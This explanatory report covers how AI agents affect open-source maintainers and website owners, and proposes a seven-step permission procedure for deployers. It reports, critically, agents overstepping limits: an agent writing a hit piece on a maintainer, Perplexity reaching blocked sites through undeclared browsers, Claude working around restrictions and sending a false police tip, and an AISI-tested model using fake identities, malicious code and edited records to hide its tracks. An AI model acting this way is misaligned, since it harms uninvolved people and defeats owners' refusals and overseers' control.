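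The reports then improved. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem by April, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had risen to 15 or 16 per cent. But reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and by May curl was getting more than one a day, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). On these figures, reports of genuine vulnerabilities rose from about one every ten weeks to about one a week, while other reports rose from about two a week to about six. The newer reports that did not describe a vulnerability were also long and plausible, so the better submissions took up more of the maintainers' time than the slop had.

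In October, curl received about ten reports of flaws a day for much of a week. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI. People who object to AI had urged him to ignore them, but he replied that most are accurate and that ignoring a real flaw would leave curl's users exposed. He and some colleagues also sell support for curl, so they have contracts to fulfil.

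Maintainers can't easily dismiss reports of even trivial security flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the curl project considered dismissing every low-severity report. The obstacle is the CVE system, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. If curl refuses to list a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will list it. Declining a report therefore doesn't end the matter, as declining a new feature can, because the vulnerability still exists.

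curl changed the procedure instead. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub, where others can help to assess them. Over 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. By mid-November the project had received more than 50 reports in this way, according to his weekly email of 14 November 2026.

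### Limits that maintainers can enforce

GitHub already let maintainers limit who could open pull requests on a public repository, but only for up to six months at a time. In February 2026 it added two settings that do not expire, described in *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). One turns off pull requests and hides existing ones. The other lets only collaborators, people with write access to the project, open new ones. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) lists two more from June: a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open, and an option to let only collaborators create issues.

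GitHub enforces these settings itself, so they work even on agents that never read a policy. They also apply to everybody else. If the driver's maintainers restrict both issues and pull requests to collaborators, the florist can't report the fault through either, with or without an agent.

Capping open pull requests is a gentler measure. After a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests, curl reduced the number each contributor may have open at once to two. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg complains about contributors who paste in long machine-written explanations, perhaps because they don't understand their own agent's work. The cap applies to all contributors, whether or not they use AI, so curl doesn't need to detect AI use. Someone could still exceed the cap by using several accounts.

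Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, wrote a tool called Vouch that lets a project keep a list of people whom existing contributors have vouched for. An automated check stops others from submitting code to protected areas. Contributors can also "denounce" somebody, which blocks that person. Ghostty adopted Vouch in early 2026. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports that projects can combine their lists, so a contributor trusted in one project can be recognised in another.

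Vouching requires newcomers to persuade a person before sending code, which restores some of the effort that agents removed. This is hard on shy beginners, and a shared list can spread an unfair denunciation. Vouching also covers the account holder rather than her software, so once she is on the list, her agent can use her account.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib that replaced one function with a faster equivalent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The change addressed a "good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the issue was meant for human contributors.

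The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an article accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he recounts that the agent speculated about his insecurity, presented invented details as fact and searched for personal information to use against him. A second article, *Two Hours of War* (2026), listed lessons such as "Research is weaponizable". The agent later apologised but kept sending pull requests to other projects.

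The agent's article mainly argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits. Shambaugh answered in a follow-up that he had spent longer writing up the issue than the fix would have taken, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code anyway. Shambaugh found that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its article and not his. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from him that AI had fabricated. His blog blocks AI scrapers, and he guesses that a chatbot made up the quotations when it could not open the page.

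The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's later post, *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent found bugs in scientific software, sent fixes and blogged about its work. When the agent reported maintainers' comments, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down." The operator denied ordering the attack but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

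Outsiders cannot check that denial. The agent was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours in, which Shambaugh takes as evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. He puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the article without direction, 20 per cent that its operator directed it, and 5 per cent that a person was posing as an AI. The last two possibilities matter for blame, but a maintainer who has just closed a pull request faces the same article in all three cases.

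Closing the pull request rejected the code, but the agent could still comment, publish and approach other projects. To stop that, a refusal has to reach someone who can switch the agent off or change its instructions. The operator had told the agent to deal with maintainers by itself, so the refusal went to a program whose instructions favoured pushing back. GitHub's terms make whoever sets up a machine account responsible for it, but Shambaugh had no way to find out who that was. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no AI company could see everything the agent did.

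The agent's software also has to treat a refusal as the end of the task, not as an obstacle to merging the code. A contributor who disagrees can leave a comment asking for an explanation, as Shambaugh suggested in his reply on GitHub. If a maintainer refused a proposal from the florist's agent, the agent could reasonably ask once, tell the florist the answer and stop. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model instead made fake accounts to pressure a maintainer.

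A maintainer can't impose either condition on her own, but the platform has more power. GitHub hosted both the pull request and the agent's website, so it could have suspended both, although Shambaugh asked it to keep the account as a public record. If the blog had been hosted elsewhere, the agent could have kept publishing after GitHub removed its account. Shambaugh calls for rules that require agents to be identifiable and traceable to their operators, and that make platforms enforce this.

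### Experiments on maintainers

The "social experiment" had a well-known predecessor. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent the Linux kernel's maintainers a handful of patches that appeared to fix small bugs but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. They used false names and did not ask anyone at the project for permission. They wanted to learn whether reviewers would notice the flaws, and said they had pointed them out before anyone could merge the patches. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects.

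The maintainers disagreed when they found out. In April 2021, after another student at the university sent patches that looked similarly worthless, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the university from contributing, writing that his community "does not appreciate being experimented on". Volunteers rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier changes and found most of them sound. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper.

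The ethics board had treated the experiment as a test of software, but its results depended on what particular volunteers did with their time. The kernel's guidelines for researchers, added in 2022, require the "explicit agreement of, and full disclosure to, the individual developers involved" for active research on their behaviour. This makes surprise tests of reviewers nearly impossible. A researcher who wants to know how maintainers treat agents can study pull requests that people have already sent, or find a project willing to take part. Sending an agent to a hundred projects to see how maintainers respond would repeat the Minnesota experiment's mistake of testing people without their consent, even if every patch were correct.

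### The case for accepting agents' work

Studies of past pull requests suggest that maintainers accept much of agents' work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code across 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 84 per cent of them, compared with 91 per cent of similar pull requests by people, and merged more than half of the accepted ones unchanged. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) collected about 456,000 pull requests from five coding agents and found that agents worked faster than people but projects accepted their work less often.

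These figures are weak evidence about unknown, unsupervised agents. Many of the pull requests probably came from people who already worked on the projects, and Watanabe and colleagues could count only pull requests that declared the tool. The models studied are also more than a year old, and the reports curl received improved sharply within a few months in 2026.

The benefit is now hard to dispute in security work. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the AI security company Aisle with 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or individual has found. Aisle's engineers checked the findings and contributed dozens of code changes. Attackers can run similar tools, so they may find the flaws first if a project turns such help away.

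Maintainers can also use agents on their own terms. Hashimoto, whose Ghostty project has some of the strictest rules, sends its new issues to an agent most mornings. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* puts the agent's success rate at 10 to 20 per cent. That rate would be very poor for an outsider's pull requests, but it is little burden to him because he chooses when to look at the results and can discard the failures without explaining why.

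By enrolling in Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, maintainers of important open-source projects can invite an outside agent to scan their code for vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how a curl maintainer applied in October by opening a pull request on Anthropic's repository. On 5 November, a single email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with suggested patches.

The curl team confirmed five of the scan's 45 findings as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Stenberg did not complain about the number of findings, since curl had asked for the scan, but the team still had to sort through all of them.

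## Withdrawing permission and blocking agents

The curl team had asked for the 45 findings it had to sort through, but some owners never ask for an agent's visits or later change their minds. These owners can respond with anything from a short message to closing the user's account.

### Six steps an owner can take

Suppose agents from one company, AgentCo, keep putting the online shop's last few power supplies into baskets while they compare prices elsewhere. Other customers then see the item as sold out. The shop could take these steps, starting with the mildest:

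| Step | Cost to the shop | Cost to a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request with a clear message | Some programming, and agents may ignore it | She does that step herself or buys elsewhere |
| Limit how often an agent may act | Little, but slow agents can still hold stock | A delay |
| Challenge the visitor to pass a test | Some customers give up | A few seconds, or a failed order if nobody is there to help |
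| Block one signer or one access token | The orders those agents would have placed | With a signer, all of AgentCo's users lose access; with a token, only its holder does |
| Send the developer a notice | Staff or lawyers' time, and a wait | Nothing until the developer acts |
| Suspend the user's account | A customer, and perhaps an appeal to deal with | Her order history and her own access to the shop |

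Websites usually apply a rate limit to each internet address. That works for a customer at home, but thousands of AgentCo's users may share a few of the company's addresses, so one busy user can use up the allowance for everyone at the same address. If agents sign their requests or send a code for each user, the shop can count requests per agent or per user instead.

A challenge may be a CAPTCHA or an automatic check of the browser. Cloudflare suggests challenges to customers who don't want to block suspicious traffic outright, because a challenge gives real people a chance to proceed. If the agent is working in the florist's browser, she can solve the CAPTCHA herself, but if it is reordering labels at night, the order fails or waits until morning.

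An agent also cannot tell from a puzzle why the shop is using it. If the shop only wants to keep out fraudsters, the florist can solve the puzzle and let her agent carry on. But if the shop wants people to do their own shopping, solving the puzzle for the agent defeats its purpose.

A block on AgentCo's signature is more precise, since customers' own browsers don't send that signature. But when a platform signs requests for many businesses, blocking its signature blocks them all. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, propose that platforms add a line to each request naming the operator behind it. The shop could then refuse one operator and keep serving the others, if it trusted the platform to name them correctly. Where agents use an API, the owner can revoke a single token, much as a GitHub organisation can suspend an installed app.

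Notifying the developer, AgentCo, is slower, but AgentCo can change how its agents use baskets at every shop. The notice also helps the shop in court. Power Ventures, for example, became liable for what it did after Facebook's letter. But a developer can refuse, as Meta did when Amazon asked it to remove the store from Muse.

Suspending accounts penalizes users, who have the least control over how an agent behaves. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with agents like OpenClaw. The florist may not know that her agent holds stock it doesn't buy. A warning would let her switch to another agent, so suspension makes more sense for someone who ignores the warning or uses agents for fraud.

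Whichever step the shop chooses, blocking AgentCo while the florist's agent is paying may leave her unsure whether she has bought anything. The shop can avoid this by refusing new baskets but letting payments that have already started go through.

Some platforms block or slow down agents without telling anyone. Pattison and colleagues object that users then can't tell what has gone wrong, so they can't choose a different agent or a site more open to agents. Secrecy has some value against fraudsters, who learn from a clear refusal that the site has detected them, but none against an honest agent, which would have stopped if asked.

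### What a refusal needs to contain

A web server usually refuses a request by returning the status code 403, "forbidden". If an online shop returns only this code, an agent can't determine whether the shop bans all agents, bans them only from the checkout, or distrusts the address the request came from. The agent might then abandon a shop that would have let it read the product page, or keep repeating an order that the shop will never accept.

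An honest agent needs to distinguish four refusals:

| Refusal | Status code | What the message should add | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 403 | That the refusal covers the whole site | Stop and tell the user |
| Not this action | 403 | Which action, and whether the user may do it herself | Leave that step to the user |
| Too fast | 429 | How long to wait | Wait, then try again |
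| Pay first | 402 | The price and what it buys | Pay within the user's limits, or ask her |

Because the first two share a code, the difference has to be in the message. An internet standard called RFC 9457 sets out a few fields for machine-readable error messages and lets each site add its own. The shop could use it to refuse an order like this (the last two fields are additions to the standard ones):

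```
{
  "type": "/refusals/agent-orders",
  "title": "Agents may not place orders",
  "status": 403,
  "detail": "Agents may read product pages. The customer must place the order.",
  "refused_action": "place_order",
  "retryable": false
}
```

In March 2026 Cloudflare began using this format for errors that its own network generates. If an agent exceeds a rate limit, the message gives a waiting time, such as 30 seconds, and advises the agent to double the wait after each further refusal and stop after five. For deliberate blocks, it advises the agent not to retry and to contact the site's owner. The messages also give agents much less text to process. Cloudflare's ordinary web page for a rate-limit error came to 14,252 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads), while the new version came to 256.

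Cloudflare sorts these errors into ten categories, but they don't match the four refusals. "Access denied" covers deliberate blocks of every kind, so an agent still can't tell a ban on agents from a ban on one action. No category covers payment. Owners can supply the missing information by writing their own structured messages for agents, while people see a normal page. An agent gets the structured message only if it requests that format, and one that accepts any format gets the page written for people.

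### Charging agents for access

In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private trial of pay per crawl, which lets website owners charge crawlers for access to their pages. It uses HTTP status code 402, "payment required", which had gone largely unused for decades. The owner sets one price per request for the whole site, then decides for each crawler whether to admit it free, charge it or block it. A crawler can offer to pay when it requests a page. If it makes no offer, it receives a 402 response with the price. Cloudflare handles the billing.

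Owners who prefer to negotiate can put contact details in the response instead. Cloudflare's *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* gives the example of an email address and a phone number for licensing enquiries.

There is little evidence that many crawlers pay. Godberry Studios reported in 2026 that pay per crawl was still in private beta. It also cited a Cloudflare figure of more than a billion 402 responses a day, but that figure includes ordinary online shops' payment errors, and a 402 response is only a request for money. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that visits to TollBit's paywall for bots rose about 360 per cent from the first to the second quarter of 2025, but those visits were not necessarily payments.

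On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare announced a move towards "pay per use", in which publishers earn money when their work appears in an answer. An AI service may cite a page in thousands of answers after a single crawl, so the number of crawls is a poor measure of the page's value. Crawl counts also include repeat visits to unchanged pages, which, according to PPC Land, make up more than half of the crawling by bots Cloudflare considers legitimate.

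Cloudflare is testing two ways of paying for content. In one, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results. In the other, You.com lets an agent buy a single piece of premium content when it needs it. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either. On the same day, Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a service that would let owners charge for any page, dataset, API or MCP tool. Buyers would pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency.

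Larger publishers have had more success with direct deals. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on* counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but concedes that licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost.

Charging for pages suits a newspaper better than the printer manufacturer, which wants customers to learn which power supply fits. A charge might also protect the importer's fault form, since sending a thousand test messages at ten cents a report would cost $100. But the florist would also have to pay to report a dangerous product.

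Agents also need spending limits. The florist agreed to spend $40 on a part but said nothing about fees for reading pages, and a dishonest site could charge for a worthless page. Her agent's developer could let it spend a few cents on such fees without asking her and require her approval for anything more.

### How much traffic agents cause

Owners often justify blocking bots by the load on their servers. Most of the measured load comes from crawlers that collect training data. Weiss and colleagues report that in June 2026, 52 per cent of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network were for training. Crawlers with mixed purposes, such as search and training, accounted for over 36 per cent. That leaves less than 12 per cent for everything else, including fetches for a waiting user. PPC Land reports that user-initiated actions made up only 2 per cent of AI bot activity in September 2025.

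Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 per cent in a year, or about eightyfold, according to the security company HUMAN Security (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But training crawlers made up 67.5 per cent of AI traffic, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, an article on the same research, reports that agents remained a tiny percentage of the total.

News sites and other publishers see more user-triggered fetches. According to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of the year. Between the second and fourth quarters, training crawls fell by about 15 per cent, while visits by bots that retrieve pages to answer users' questions rose by about 33 per cent. People ask chatbots about some subjects, such as news, far more often than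 others, so an owner learns more from her own server logs than from either company's averages.

The number of requests is also a poor guide to the load they put on a website. Websites keep copies of popular pages in a cache, and serving those copies takes little computing. Research by Cloudflare and ETH Zurich, summarised by PPC Land, found that over 90 per cent of the pages that large crawlers process have unique content. Caches are little help with these pages, because few other visitors request them. An agent checking the page for a popular power supply is more likely to get a cached copy.

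Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Pattison and colleagues add that training scrapers still cause most of the load. If the platforms' figure is right and two in every hundred customers use agents, those two generate 29 per cent of customer traffic. A rate limit would reduce their traffic without blocking them.

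### How many people a detector stops

If agents don't identify themselves, the shop has to infer which visitors are agents from signs such as their speed or the reputation of their internet address. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that an agent built into a browser uses the same links, buttons and forms as the user. The agent may therefore differ only slightly from a human visitor, and any detector will make mistakes.

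When few visitors are agents, even a detector that rarely mistakes people for agents can stop many people. For example, a hypothetical shop gets a million visits, 2 per cent of them by agents. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human visits, so it flags 19,000 visits by agents and 9,800 by people.

| | Visits | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
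| Agents | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| People | 980,000 | 9,800 | 970,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 28,800 | 971,200 |

The shop stops 19,000 agents and 9,800 people, so about a third of the visitors it stops are people. That share depends heavily on how common agents are. If agents made 20 per cent of visits, the same detector would stop 190,000 agents and 8,000 people, so only 4 per cent of those stopped would be people. If agents made 0.2 per cent of visits, it would stop 1,900 agents and 9,980 people, so 84 per cent would be people.

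Suppose 3 per cent of people's visits end in an order. If the shop blocked everyone the detector flags, it would lose about 294 orders from people. If it challenged them instead, and nine in ten of the people passed, it would lose about 29. In both cases it might also lose orders from agents. If agents buy as often as people do, the 19,000 it stops would have placed 570 orders.

A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of customers probably flags some groups more often than others. Someone who uses a screen reader, or who shares an internet address with a whole university, may look more like a program than most customers do.

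### Blocking whole categories of bots

Many owners leave these decisions to a network such as Cloudflare. Since July 2026 its customers, including those on free plans, have had separate controls for search, training and agents. The agent control covers bots that fetch pages for chatbot users and AI models that operate a person's browser. On new sites, the default setting blocks agents on pages with advertisements. Lee and Becker say this is because an advertisement signals that the owner wants a person to see the page.

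Cloudflare also has a category for bots that complete purchases, but it isn't one of the three basic controls, so a small shop can't use them to let agents read its pages but not buy anything.

Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's strictest training setting has blocked those crawlers completely since 15 September. A site that uses this setting may disappear from search results, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google alone provides about 88 per cent of referral traffic. A milder setting, "Disallow AI Training", lets the three crawlers in for search and states the owner's objection to training in robots.txt, but Cloudflare can't enforce that objection once Google has the page. An owner who objects only to shopping agents doesn't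 need to use the training control.

### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

Blocks also fail when blocked software sends new requests under another identity. In August 2025, after investigating complaints from its customers, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing this.

For its test, Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It disallowed all bots in robots.txt and added firewall rules to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. Then it asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed descriptions of their contents. Cloudflare observed that when a site blocked the declared bot, more requests came from addresses Perplexity hadn't published, made to look like they were from an ordinary browser. It estimated three to six million of these undeclared requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones. When a block succeeded, Perplexity's answers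 became vaguer and drew on other websites.

In the same test, by contrast, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped. It stopped again when Cloudflare removed the robots.txt rule and showed it a block page instead. The second result matters more now that OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will obey robots.txt.

Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that its assistant fetches pages only when a user asks a question, and doesn't store them or train on them. It said Cloudflare had mistaken three to six million daily requests from Browserbase, a remote-browser company, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their tools.

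Perplexity is right that the test involved user-triggered fetches, since Cloudflare's staff asked the questions. So the test doesn't show that Perplexity secretly crawls the web on its own initiative. But the owner of these sites had also refused Perplexity's user-triggered fetches and enforced the refusal with a firewall. In its reply, Perplexity doesn't explain how it was able to describe pages on unknown domains that had blocked its declared bots. If it reached them through Browserbase, it was still responsible for the visit.

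Perplexity's figure for the undeclared traffic is at most 1.5 per cent of Cloudflare's lowest estimate. Outsiders cannot check Cloudflare's estimate, because the company said only that it had identified the traffic with machine learning and network signals.

Cloudflare said its detectors scored all the hidden traffic it had observed as automated and none of it could pass a challenge, but owners can't count on that lasting. TollBit reports that wider blocking by publishers and the arrival of AI browsers have led developers to use automated browsers, often run by other companies. These are harder to attribute than a bot that announces its name. A shop that blocks every declared agent may therefore receive many of the same visits later without knowing who sent them.

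## Checking for permission before an agent acts

Owners use rate limits, blocks and notices to deal with an agent after it has arrived. Before the agent touches any outside system, its deployer can work out which ones the task involves and what their owners allow. The florist is unlikely to do this before asking for help with her printer, but her agent's developer can build the steps into the product so that she only has to answer the questions that remain. An organisation that runs many agents, or tests them on real websites, has to work through the steps itself.

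### A procedure in seven steps

1. List the outside systems the task may touch, with the owner of each and a way to contact her. If the agent needs a system that is not on the list, it pauses until somebody adds it.
2. Put each action into one of four classes: reading, state-changing and reversible, irreversible, or reaching a person.
3. Look for the owner's permission for each class of action.
4. Decide in advance what the agent will do where the owner has said nothing.
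5. Stop at a refusal instead of looking for another route.
6. Record each action and the permission behind it.
7. Tell the owner if something goes wrong.

The classes in step 2 depend on an action's effect. Searching a shop's website and reporting a fault to the importer both involve submitting a form, but the search returns a list of products, while the fault report gives an employee something to read. Opening a link can also change things, for example when a link in an email cancels a subscription. If an action fits two classes, the stricter one applies. Opening a pull request counts as reaching a person because the driver's maintainers can't get back the time they spend reading it, even though they can close it with one click.

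An app installation or a scoped token is the best answer to step 3, because the owner has approved a list of what the agent may do. Without one, the deployer can read the terms of service, the permission files and, for a code project, the contributing guide. If these conflict, permission granted to this particular agent should outweigh a general rule against bots. Otherwise, the agent should follow the stricter rule.

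Many owners will have published nothing about agents. Asking each of them for permission would create another burden, because those requests also reach people. An importer would be worse off with a thousand polite enquiries from agents than with five fault reports. The default in step 4 therefore has to settle most cases, and implied consent is a reasonable guide to it. People put up public pages for others to read, so the agent may read them at a modest pace. It may take a reversible action, such as placing an order the user can cancel, if the page exists for that purpose and the user has approved the action. It should leave irreversible actions to the user or wait for the owner's agreement, because the owner can't undo a mistake. If an action would reach a person, the agent can write the message, but the user should read it and decide whether to send it.

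These defaults create extra work. The florist would have to approve the conditions for night-time label orders in advance. A user who wants quotes from fifty suppliers would have to read fifty messages before they go out, which is tedious, but otherwise the suppliers would receive messages that the user hadn't checked.

For step 5, a refusal can be a line in a permission file, a "forbidden" error, a closed pull request or an email. "Another route" means any further attempt to get the same thing from the same owner, such as using a different account or internet address, or asking a colleague of the person who said no. Buying the power supply from another shop is not another route, because a different owner decides. A server crash is not a refusal, so the agent can try again later. If the agent meets a CAPTCHA, it should hand over to the user.

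A record for step 6 can be short. For the fault report, it might look like this:

```
system:      importer's fault form
action:      send one fault report
class:       reaches a person
permission:  form page, 5 December 2026: "Report a fault with your product"
approved by: florist, after reading the text
result:      sent, reference 20817
```

The permission line has to point to something the owner wrote or did. An entry that read only "authorised" would record the agent's opinion.

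If something goes wrong, the owner needs to know what the agent did and when, how to find the traces it left, and whom to call. The deployer can provide this quickly only if it kept the record and contact details from step 1.

### The florist's four systems

| System | Class of action | Where to look for the owner's rules | If the owner has said nothing | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
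| Manufacturer's product page | Reading | robots.txt, terms of service | The agent reads the page | It looks for the part number elsewhere |
| Online shop | State-changing, reversible until the parcel leaves | Terms of service, permission files, messages at the checkout | The agent fills the basket and the florist approves the order | She orders the part herself or uses another shop |
| Importer's fault form | Reaching a person | The form's own instructions, terms of service | The agent drafts one report and the florist sends it | She telephones or writes |
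| Driver project | Reaching a person | Contributing guide, AI policy, repository settings | The florist describes the fault and offers the fix | The agent keeps the fix on her own computer |

If the shop has sold out, the agent has to start again at step 1 with the next shop, including checking its terms. The deployer can save time by approving a few shops beforehand.

The driver project is the hardest of the four. Its maintainers have said nothing about AI, but their general invitation to contribute still stands, so some deployers would let the agent open the pull request itself. The stricter default takes the florist a few extra minutes, but it lets the maintainers hear first from somebody who can describe what the printer did.

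### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of failure at several of these steps in the company's own tests that year. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

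On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and filled in the police's tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions banned logins, purchases, new accounts, personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions."

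The procedure allows an agent to take only the actions that somebody has classified and found permission for. A list of forbidden actions would leave open anything its author missed, and it is easy to miss something. Under the procedure, the agent would not have sent anything through the police tip form by default, because the form reaches a person. The police do invite tips, but only from people who know something about the case.

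The rule against submitting "anything destructive" might have covered a false tip, but only if the model recognised that the tip could waste an investigator's time. Software can detect a form submission without judging its effects, so it can hold every submission until a person approves it. Better wording alone might not have prevented the false tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a separate case in which the model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

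Random selection also made step 1 impossible, because nobody can find the owners of unknown pages in advance. Anthropic could have run the same test on saved copies of web pages, or let the model read live pages without submitting anything.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They said it had taken two months to detect and report the tip, and called the delay "unacceptable". The spam filter limited the harm. Without it, a detective could have spent weeks on the tip before anyone at Anthropic noticed that it was false. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

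### The AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a more serious failure on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI counted 19 actions that agents took outside the test against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

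In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. As in the matplotlib case, a refusal did not end the task. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

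AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to use the connection only for that, or to leave people alone, because it had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the information they needed.

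Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests with internet access. Even a full agreement would not have included permission from the maintainer, who had no part in the test, or from GitHub, which confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms.

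For this test, step 1 would have listed only the simulated network and a few sites that supply tools. AISI could then have blocked everything else at the network level, whatever the model did. AISI is now building such controls and will require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

AISI handled the notice better. Its security team spotted data leaving through an anonymity network and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind, and contacted others the agent had affected. The Philadelphia police waited much longer, mainly because Anthropic took a long time to find the tip. AISI was also partly lucky, since it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation, and the agent's first unsanctioned actions were on 25 July.

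### Published permission for security testing

Some owners invite strangers to test their systems for security flaws. They publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out which systems outsiders may examine, which methods they may use and how to report what they find. Since 2020 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has required federal civilian agencies to publish one. Under CISA's template, the publishing agency agrees to treat research as authorised, and not to pursue legal action over it, if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. This is express consent, which a researcher could cite if accused of unauthorised access.

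The consent extends only as far as the policy's scope clause. CISA's template excludes every service the agency has not listed, including its suppliers' systems. It also prohibits attempts to deceive staff and tests that overload a service. A researcher who confirms a flaw or comes across sensitive data must stop and report it. A deployer therefore has to check that the policy permits both the system and the method. Under a policy like this, Mythos 5 would have had no permission to deceive the maintainer even if the project had been in scope.

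Companies often publish similar policies. Some offer rewards for useful reports, and some restrict automated scanning. An agent that works on many targets has to read each policy separately, because one owner may forbid a method that another welcomes.

A related file, security.txt, tells people where to report a flaw and sits in the site's ".well-known" folder. Under RFC 9116, the 2022 standard, the owner must include a contact and an expiry date, and can link to a disclosure policy. The file applies only to the domain where it sits, not to subdomains. Under the same standard, the file's presence or absence neither grants nor denies permission to test. That permission has to come from the policy, though deployers can easily misread the file itself as an invitation.

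Suppose the florist's agent, while filling in the importer's fault form, notices signs that the site may be exposing other customers' reports. Trying to open one would be a security test. If the importer has no disclosure policy, the agent should stop there and tell the florist, who can report what the agent saw to the address in security.txt. That address is also useful for step 7, because the people who read messages sent there are used to hearing about problems.

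### Claims of authorisation

An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 suggests that deployers cannot shorten the procedure by asking the agent whether it has permission. It covers four incidents in which a Claude model broke into real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and none of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

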